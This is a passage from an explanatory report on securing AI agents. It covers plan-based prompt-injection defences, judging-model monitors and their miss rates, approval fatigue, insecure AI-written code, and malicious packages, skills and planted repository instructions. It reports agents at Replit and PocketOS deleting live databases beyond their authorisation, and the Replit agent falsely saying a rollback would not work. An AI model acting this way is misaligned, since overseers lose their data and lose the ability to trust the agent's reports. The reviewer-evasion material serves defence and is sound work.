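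For the invoice agent, the plan might be to extract the order number and amount from the invoice, look up the order, and pay the supplier named on the order if the amounts match. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the first model finished the plan before anyone opened the invoice.

This separation, which Simon Willison had proposed earlier, still leaves the data open to attack. A dishonest invoice could contain a false account number, and a correct plan might then pay the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy. For example, a company could require account numbers to come from the supplier's record, and the interpreter would then block a payment to a number taken from an invoice.

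*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email and banking, while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. The paper calls this a substantially better trade-off than defences that rely on the model to spot an attack offer.

CaMeL would probably also prevent the renewal, since a plan for paying matched invoices has no step for renewing subscriptions. But the company would lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent. Any invoice that needed an unplanned step would go to a clerk, or back to the first model with a new request. CaMeL also gives little protection if the trusted request is too broad. If someone asks the agent to keep invoice processing running no matter what, the first model might include a renewal in the plan.

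Later work has focused on making the plans easier to check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python, whose features make it hard to guarantee where data will go, with a smaller language designed for security. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state which events must come before or after others, so that software can verify a plan before running it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also recommends keeping the sandbox, because CaMeL controls only individual tool calls, while a sandbox limits the whole system.

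### Fixed rules and a second model

Fixed rules produce the same decision every time, and an administrator can read them, but they have to rely on simple signs. The payment policy catches the renewal because the renewal has no purchase order, but would miss it if the company had an open order for the document-signing supplier. A second model could recognise a renewal notice from its wording and handle cases that nobody thought to write a rule for.

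Companies now use a second model this way mainly for coding agents, since nobody can list every safe command in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that judges each risky action before it runs. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the judging model.

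At launch, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. At those rates, the two stages would block about 120 of the invoice agent's legitimate calls a month, and the first stage alone would block about 2,550. However, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

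In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judging model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This is a problem for Errico's design, in which a request to "clean up my test data" can make the policy allow a deletion it would normally refuse. That saves the user some trouble if the data really is test data, but an agent can be wrong about that, so a vague request is a poor reason to allow a deletion that nobody can undo.

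OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested it on artificial cases. The results for the different kinds of control are:

| Control | Dangerous actions stopped | Ordinary work blocked | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAP, restrictive policy | All of 879 attempts | Unknown, possibly all of it | 53 milliseconds |
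| Claude Code's judging model at launch | 83% of 52 real cases of overreach; 94% of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 0.4% of actions | An extra model call for risky actions |
| Codex's reviewer | 90% of artificial overreach; 99% of artificial prompt injections | At most 0.9% of the requests it reviewed | An extra model call for actions outside the sandbox |

The rows can't be ranked because each developer used its own cases. Uchibeke estimates that screening by a model adds 50 to 200 milliseconds per call, so delay isn't a strong reason to prefer either kind of control.

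Anthropic also commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the judging model on. Only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there was little room for improvement. The reviewer made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of its reviewer.

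Trębacz and colleagues say that red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands, and that they don't expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees. This supports giving fixed rules authority over the model when a company uses both, so that the model can escalate a payment the rules allow but can't approve one they refuse. Anthropic has moved towards this by adding a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that its judging model is designed never to approve.

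### Approval wears out

Asking a person to approve doubtful actions works less well the more often it happens. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's first report on auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic's August report describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the judging model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

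The testers were working on someone else's code and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own systems would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since the judging model is part of its product. But fatigue, unlike either of these points, explains why the testers got worse as the session went on.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch the control off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that begins with "python", and such commands can do almost anything.

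Companies can greatly reduce the number of approval requests without giving up control. Sandboxing cut them by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because commands that stay inside the sandbox don't need approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven, and in four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue. Only three actions led to a question for the user.

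The 713 approvals still carry some risk because the reviewer makes mistakes too. But a person who gets three questions can think about each one, and some evidence suggests that people do when the question matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

### Which actions deserve a person

A clerk who spent two minutes approving each of the invoice agent's roughly 455 daily payments would need about 15 hours a day. If the policy escalated only 2% of them, the clerk would review about nine a day and have time to look up the supplier before deciding.

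Those nine should be cases where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, and where the approver knows something that the software doesn't. For the three agents in our example, this would include:

- entering into or renewing a contract
- changing a supplier's bank details, or paying an account for the first time
- deleting live data or backups
- sending customer records outside the company
- giving an agent more access.

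Routine searches and payments that match an order don't belong on the list. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, but a person doesn't have to do it. Comparing the packaging invoice with the purchase order is enough.

The approver should also have the authority to make the decision. The head of accounts payable may be able to release a $1,200 payment but not sign a contract, so the renewal goes to purchasing.

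Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests, so that people agreed to one action while the agent carried out another. The gateway should therefore build the request from the action it is holding, without using the agent's summary. The request should give specifics, such as "Renew DocSign for 12 months, $1,200, no purchase order", because purchasing can't make an informed decision from "Allow the agent to use the payments tool?"

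### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a software-industry community called SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. Those warnings were only text input to the model. The agent still had permission to write to the database, and Lemkin had no way to enforce a freeze on Replit's platform. He also had not realised that the platform used one database for both development and live data. After a query returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands against the live records.

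Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wrote that it had panicked and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, wouldn't work. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause, since models can produce plausible but false explanations of their actions. Its claim about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. After an incident like this, people should check the recovery options themselves.

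Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company made several changes:

| Weakness | What Replit changed |
|---|---|
| One database for development and live data | Separate databases, with the agent limited to development by default |
| A freeze that was only an instruction | A mode for planning and discussion in which the agent can't change anything |
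| A false statement about recovery | Better rollback, and access for the agent to Replit's documentation |

The first change is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on what the agent understands. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a true freeze, since it applies only while someone uses it. A company can enforce a freeze today by removing the agent's write permission, and can test it by trying a harmless change, which should fail.

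### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost data in a similar deletion in April 2026. Its founder was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent was working on a problem in staging, a copy of the system for testing. The agent found a token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, on the founder's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume and that Railway's API did not require confirmation.

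Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. People normally deleted volumes through Railway's website, which gave them 48 hours to change their minds. The agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately.

PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the software interface are now also delayed by 48 hours.

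Several controls could have stopped the deletion. A sandbox could have kept the agent from reading the token, and a limit on outgoing connections could have blocked Railway's address. A token limited to the staging project would have kept the agent from reaching the live database. A gateway that checked only the agent's approved tools would probably have missed the deletion, because the agent sent its command directly to Railway. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, since an agent can also misuse an approved tool.

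### Undoing what gets through

Both companies got their data back, but neither could have counted on it. A delay before deletion lets someone cancel an otherwise irreversible action. It works only if someone notices in time, and a 48-hour delay can expire over a weekend. The system should notify a person as soon as an agent requests a deletion, and the agent shouldn't be able to shorten the delay.

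An agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete backups, and the backups should be stored in a different account from the live data. Restoring a backup loses any changes made since the backup was made. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a newer option that returns a live database to a chosen moment. One Replit plan keeps seven days of history, so this option can't undo a deletion discovered later than that.

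Companies should check how each system handles deletions made through its API as well as on its website, since agents mostly use the API. For our company's server agent, an engineer could create a disposable test volume, delete it with the agent's credentials and try to restore it.

The payment system could also hold the invoice agent's payments until four o'clock and then release them together, which would give staff a few hours to cancel a mistake. Most suppliers wouldn't notice, because they allow weeks for payment. Nothing similar works for a leaked customer record, so for the agent that drafts customer replies, limits on what it can read and where it can send data matter much more than any means of recovery.

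## Checking software that AI has written

The code an agent writes keeps running after its task is done, even if the agent's access ends then. Suppose suppliers keep phoning a clerk at the invoice company to ask when they'll be paid, so the clerk has an AI tool build a web page where suppliers can sign in and look up their invoices. The page works the same afternoon, but the web address of each invoice ends in its number, and a supplier who changes the number sees another supplier's invoice, including the bank details.

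This page could involve three separate problems. The model wrote a flaw into the code. The clerk who published the application couldn't review it, so nobody was likely to notice the flaw. An attacker could also have targeted the coding agent through a file or package it read while building the page. A code scanner may find some flaws, but it doesn't control who can publish an application, and it may run too late to stop an attack on the agent.

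### How often the code is insecure

The best-known figure, from 2025, comes from Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools. The company gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks and found security flaws in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) replaces that figure with results for 11 newer models on 80 tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote secure code 68% of the time, while six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%.

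Veracode chose tasks in which the model could use either a secure or an insecure method, but a lot of ordinary code involves no such choice. It also tested the models without tools, security instructions or human review. Its results therefore don't mean that nearly half of all AI-written code is insecure.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six coding agents that could build and run their code. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked the agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. The agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the original attack in only 25%.

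In one task, the Kimi K3 model rebuilt a feature for importing files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. The model had used a standard file-reading function that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Someone trying the feature with ordinary files would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

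Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, each from a project whose developers had already made the mistake. Those developers would have scored zero, so the 25% doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from five coding agents and from people. The pull requests came from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Software searched 8,933 of them for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was about nine times as long as a human's.

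*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise finds that, in most cases, agents' changes cause later bugs about as often as people's do. These comparisons are reassuring, but people may give agents easier tasks, and a pattern search wouldn't find the missing check on the clerk's page. Counts of flaws in published code also vary with the method. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's study of 7,703 files attributed to AI, 12.1% of which contained a detectable flaw.

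Results vary widely by type of flaw. Veracode counts code that is secure, while Wu and colleagues count code that both works and is secure, so the percentages in the table are comparable only within each test.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Read or forge protected data | Veracode | 87% |
| SQL injection | Run commands in the database | Veracode | 83% |
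| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another visitor's browser | Veracode | 15% |
| Memory errors | Crash the program or take it over | Wu and colleagues | 34% |
| Faulty access control | Use data or functions meant for others | Wu and colleagues | 18% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server contact forbidden addresses | Wu and colleagues | 2% |
| Information exposure | Read data the program should withhold | Wu and colleagues | 1% |

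Wu and colleagues think that agents are better at protections that are part of writing code well, such as checking that data fits in the space reserved for it, than at protections that depend on an unstated policy. For example, the clerk's request didn't say that one supplier mustn't see another's invoices, because any person would have assumed it.

### Whether newer models have improved

Veracode's average security score has risen only from 55% to 56%. The average includes older models, so it would change slowly even if new models were much better, but most of the new models also scored below the average. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites other tests in which newer generations produced fewer vulnerabilities, though some remained. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) finds that putting a model in an agent harness helps slightly but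 doesn't close the gap between working and secure code. Newer models have improved on some tests, but not enough for a company to skip checking their code.

Asking coding agents for secure code can help substantially. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to avoid plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol produced working, secure code 46% of the time, up from 25%. Two other models gained 16 and 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one, and none of the four became much better at deciding which information to withhold. A company should add such a sentence to its coding agents' standing instructions, since doing so takes almost no effort.

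Insecure code already in a project can also make the code an agent adds less secure. Sun and colleagues tested five agents, including the recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of secure results was 35 percentage points lower on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91% to 42%. The drop was only about three points when the agents built a separate web application next to insecure ones.

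Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers asked agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. A separate review step is therefore worth adding, although this result doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag sound code. Companies also have a new reason to repair old flaws, because an agent may copy them into new code.

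### The open database at Moltbook

Applications built by people who can't review code tend to share a few flaws. One is a missing access check, as on the clerk's page, which confirms that a supplier has signed in but not that the invoice belongs to that supplier. Another is an exposed key, which the AI tool places in code that every visitor's browser downloads. A third is a database that answers requests from anyone, even when the page in front of it appears to restrict access.

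Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had an open database in early 2026. Its founder said that he hadn't written a single line of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by the cloud-security company whose researchers examined the site, describes how they got in:

1. They opened the site as ordinary visitors and read the code it sent to their browser. The code contained the database's address and a key.
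2. The key wasn't necessarily a problem. Supabase, the service hosting the database, allows some keys to be public and relies on row-level security, a set of rules for which records each user may read or change.
3. They used the key to request the records of several agents. With the rules in place, the database would have returned an error or an empty list. It returned the agents' secret tokens.
4. They looked for other tables and found about 4.75 million exposed records, including 1.5 million tokens, tens of thousands of email addresses and private messages.
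5. They changed a live post, which confirmed that strangers could write to the database as well as read it.

Anyone could have used an agent's token to take over its account. Some private messages also contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the harm could have spread beyond Moltbook. Write access was probably worse, because an attacker could have put hidden instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read.

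Wiz reported the open database at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook protected three tables by 23:29 and several more by 00:13, but strangers could still change posts until 00:44. The researchers then found further exposed tables, which Moltbook closed at 01:00. The repair was fast, at about three hours, but it took four rounds because Moltbook closed the gaps as the researchers found them. Blocking all access and then allowing only what the site needed would have been safer.

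Moltbook shows why a working site is poor evidence of security. It doesn't show that AI is worse than people at configuring databases, because people also leave them open without help from AI. Wiz suggests that AI tools should turn on row-level security by default, which would protect builders who have never heard of it.

### From finding an application to publishing it

A company first has to find these applications. The repository search it used to look for agents will find some, but it will miss any that a clerk built without putting the code in a repository. Lists of the company's web addresses, cloud accounts and sign-in grants can reveal others, and so can expense claims for app-building services. Staff are more likely to report their own applications if the company offers to help fix them instead of shutting them down.

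The next step is to restrict where people can publish. The company can provide one approved hosting service that requires a company login and keeps new applications private. The clerk can still build the page and show it to colleagues, but someone else must approve giving suppliers access. Banning app-building tools would be simpler but, like banning unapproved agents, would probably lead some employees to hide their use.

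The hosting service should then scan each application's code and its dependencies (the outside packages it uses). Scanners are good at finding exposed keys, many of which have a recognisable format. The company needs to replace any key that has been public, since deleting it from the page won't help if someone has copied it. Scanners often fail to detect a missing access check because there is no suspicious line to find.

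Testing the access rules directly works better. For the clerk's page, the company can create two fictitious suppliers, A and B, sign in as A, and try to read, add, change and delete B's records. It should then try the same without signing in. For a database with six tables, that makes 48 requests, which a script can repeat whenever the code changes. The script should contact the database directly as well as through the page, because that is how the Wiz researchers got in. It should also check that A can read its own invoices, since an application that refuses everyone would pass all 48 tests.

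People's time is best spent on the applications that could do the most harm:

| Who can use it | Data and actions | Required before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Only its builder | Nothing confidential | Automatic scan |
| Staff | Ordinary internal information | Scan, access tests and a named owner |
| Staff | Personal or financial data, or changes to company records | The same, plus a developer's review of logins, access rules and database settings |
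| Outsiders | Anything | The same, plus a security specialist's approval and an attempt to break in |

The clerk's page belongs in the last row. The company may decide that the review costs more than the page is worth, and instead set up its accounting software to email payment dates to suppliers.

### Invented packages and poisoned tools

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone who notices this registers the name, fills the package with hostile code, and waits for others to install it.

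In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the two main registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist, which is no better than the best model of 2024. Models with publicly downloadable weights used to average about 22%, but the one in this test made up 4.8%.

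All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several models with one package. Such attacks seem rare so far. Only about 1% of the 2,282 invented names appeared in a registry within six months, and some of those registrations may have been harmless. But at least one package contained malware, and the models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

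Churilov tested models that couldn't look anything up. An agent with access to a registry can discover that a package is missing, but once an attacker has registered the name, the package can wrongly appear safe. A list of approved packages protects against both cases.

Attackers also target coding agents through their extensions and instruction files. On 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The copies on Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the tampered copy collected information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it. Delaying new extension versions by a day would have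 avoided this attack, though the company would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

The same month, the security company Forever Security described a text file in a Downloads folder that was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Other attackers use skills, which are packaged instructions that people add to their agents. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although that doesn't show how many people lost anything. Checking a skill only at installation would miss code added later, so the company should approve a specific version and review each update.

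### A repository that gives orders

The coding agent in OpenAI's earlier example was fixing a bug when text in the repository told it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. A company needs several rules to contain this, because each rule stops a different step. (To merge a change is to add it to the main code.)

| What the agent does | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| Reads the planted instruction | None, because the agent needs to read the repository |
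| Tries to download the package | The agent's sandbox can reach only the company's store of approved packages |
| Adds the package to the project's dependency list | An automatic check rejects any pull request with an unapproved dependency |
| Disables the security test | The agent's account can't change the required tests, which run from a protected copy |
| Tries to merge its change | Only a human reviewer's account can merge |
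| Tries to put the change into production | The agent has no production credential |

The download rule matters because some packages run code as soon as someone installs them. A repository check would keep such a package out of the finished product, but by then its code would already have run on the developer's machine.

The security test also needs a protected copy, because if the repository runs whichever tests are in the agent's version, the agent can delete the test and the pull request will still pass. With all these rules in place, the reviewer sees that the bug fix has failed checks and can ask for a version without the other changes.

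The planted text can be hard to spot. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code to attack. Scanning the repository before the agent opens it is therefore useful but can't replace the rules.

### When the code triples and the reviewers don't

Suppose a team writes 40 changes a week and its reviewers have 40 hours to check them, which allows an hour per change. Suppose also that one change in 20 contains a serious flaw, and that a careful review catches 60% of these flaws. On average, the team then writes two serious flaws a week, and reviewers miss 0.8 of them.

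Coding agents now raise the output to 120 changes a week. The reviewers can spend 20 minutes on each change, or review a third of them properly. If they choose that third at random, they still catch 1.2 flaws a week. But the team now writes six, so 4.8 get through, which is six times as many as before for three times as much code.

If a share f of changes are flawed, the team writes N changes, and reviewers check R of them and catch a share d of the flaws in those, the number of flaws missed is f × (N − d × R). To get back to 0.8 missed flaws a week without more review, the agents would need to make serious flaws one-sixth as often. If their flaw rate were lower only by the ratio Kraishan found for suspicious patterns, about three flaws a week would still get through.

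Better use of the reviewers' time helps. Suppose automatic checks catch half the flaws first, and reviewers then pick the third of the changes that contains 70% of the remaining ones:

| Arrangement | Serious flaws missed per week |
|---|---|
| 40 changes, all reviewed | 0.8 |
| 120 changes, a random third reviewed | 4.8 |
| Automatic checks, then a random third reviewed | 2.4 |
| Automatic checks, then the riskiest third reviewed | 1.7 |

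Even the last arrangement misses twice as many flaws as before. The percentages are invented, so a team should use its own. But it will have trouble keeping up unless it adds reviewers, greatly improves its checks or limits how many changes agents can make to sensitive code. It can also ask agents for smaller changes. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's long pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents.

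Open-source projects, which supply many of the packages companies use, have the same problem with less money. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning that coding tools create extra review work for maintainers, many of whose projects lack reliable funding. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related pull requests generated by AI and found that projects had merged many with recurring weaknesses.

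### AI that finds and repairs flaws

AI can also do much of the checking. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies use its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their software for flaws. After one month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

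Repairs have been much slower. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and the projects had confirmed repairs for 97 of them, or 6%. The Alliance's comparison of those 97 repairs with all 10,000 findings is probably misleading, because Anthropic described the 10,000 as flaws in the partners' own software, and a count of open-source repairs would miss many of the partners' fixes.

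In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the small number of repairs strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Some secrecy is reasonable while the flaws are unrepaired, but it makes the results hard to check. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repaired findings in 113 projects.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings were genuine, because the public list contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Duplicates can be genuine flaws that someone else reported first, so the list doesn't disprove the claim. Maintainers still have to spend time on duplicates, though. Of five findings reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

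GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports before sending them to the maintainers of six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The findings still had to be checked, but maintainers no longer had to do it.

AI can write the repairs as well, though not yet reliably. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher who measured how often AI-written repairs work, and the title suggests that about half fail. A backlog of unrepaired flaws is also becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to release a repair.

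A company can repair its own code faster than someone else's open-source project, because it can release a fix as soon as it has tested it. It should also consider using different models to write and review code. In Wu and colleagues' test of six models, the best one solved 25% of the tasks securely, but 44% were solved securely by at least one model. This suggests that the models have different blind spots, though the test didn't measure how well they review each other's code.

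The company can require the AI reviewer to demonstrate each flaw on a test copy of the software before reporting it, so that developers don't receive false alarms. For the clerk's page, the report would include the exact request that fetched another supplier's invoice. After the repair, the company can resend that request to confirm that it fails, and check that suppliers can still see their own invoices.

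## Monitoring what agents do

Delaying an agent's deletions and payments helps only if someone notices a mistake before the delay ends. That requires telemetry, the records of what systems do, and people to read it. Large companies have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches telemetry, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. The invoice company may have only one analyst, who has other duties and can't spend an hour working out what led to each payment.

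### A record of one action

OpenAI lists the minimum to collect: who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant context and policy, the tool and destination, any approval or gateway decision, and the result and effect. For the document-signing renewal, which the gateway held and sent to purchasing, a complete record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an analyst can learn from it |
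|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 10:14:07 | The order of events |
| Task | Invoice task 90311 | Which other actions belong with this one |
| Started by | Head of accounts payable, morning invoice run | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Agent | Invoice agent, copy 4602, with its harness and model versions | Which copy to stop, and which others run the same software |
| Context | Renewal notice, message 5518 in the invoice mailbox | What prompted the request |
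| Tool and action | Payments: pay $1,200 | What the agent attempted |
| Destination | Supplier 340, account on file | Who would have received the money |
| Decision | Payment policy version 12, no purchase order: escalate | Which rule applied |
| Approval | Purchasing manager declined at 11:32 | Who made the final decision |
| Result | Gateway returned "declined" to the harness | What the agent received in reply |
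| Effect | No payment in the payment system's ledger | What changed |

The last two fields can differ. For example, a slow reply can make a completed payment look like a failure, so the effect should come from the payment system's own ledger. With both fields, an analyst can tell a blocked attempt from a completed payment, which greatly affects how serious an incident is.

The company should record every action, including those the gateway allows. A fraudulent invoice from March may not be discovered until June, and the investigation will then start from a payment that nobody questioned at the time.

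Agents shouldn't be able to alter these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. Either measure would have saved the firewall logs in their example of the patching agent.

### Joining records from different systems

No single system can supply a complete record of what an agent does. OpenAI describes three complementary sources: the gateway, the harness, and endpoint telemetry, which comes from software that monitors a laptop or server. The affected system's log is a fourth source.

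| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The attempted action, the authority behind it and the decision | Actions that bypass the gateway |
| Endpoint | Which programs ran, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted | The purpose of the activity |
| Harness | What the agent read, what it requested and the reasons it gave | Activity outside the harness |
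| Payment system | Whether money moved | The task behind the payment, unless the request included a task number |

A shared task number joins these records. The harness attaches it to each request, the gateway checks it against the agent's certificate, and the payment system stores it with the payment. Endpoint software usually doesn't track tasks, but the harness can record which server and process each copy of the agent uses. An analyst can then match the endpoint's records to a task by process and time.

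Joined records are also useful when they disagree:

| Disagreement | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| The ledger contains a payment that the gateway never handled | Someone has found another route or stolen a credential |
| The agent's closing note reports a payment that isn't in the ledger | The payment failed, or the agent never requested it |
| The server contacted an address that no tool call explains | The agent ran code that made its own connection, or another program did |

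An agent's own account is not sufficient evidence of what it did. The six agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

### How far common formats have got

A company with agents from four suppliers could end up with four names for the same field. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, is trying to prevent this. It records each operation as a span, with a start and an end, and groups related spans into a trace. Processing one invoice would produce one trace, with a span for each call to the model or a tool.

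OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for details such as the agent's ID and version, the conversation and the model. If every supplier used these names, an analyst could use a single search to find everything that one version of an agent did.

The names in OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry itself is mature and graduated from its parent foundation's development programme in May 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). But the AI conventions have already renamed the field for the model's provider, and they did not cover MCP at first, according to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by 21 August. Everything in that repository still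 had the status "Development" on 4 December, according to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026).

If an upgrade renames a field, a security alert that searches for the old name will stop finding anything, without an error message. A company should pin the version it uses and test its alerts after every upgrade.

Suppliers are adopting the format anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces to customers' existing monitoring tools. Adding the conventions to a new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing the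 plan and the code.

Developers also use traces mainly to find slow or expensive calls, so traces can lack information a security team needs. The standard agent fields describe the model and the conversation, but the invoice company would have to add its own fields for the gateway's decision and the effect on the ledger. Many companies also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A 1% sample is enough to measure average speed, but it would discard the records of about 99 of every 100 harmful actions. The company should therefore send its security records to a store that keeps all of them.

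### What NIST heard about monitoring

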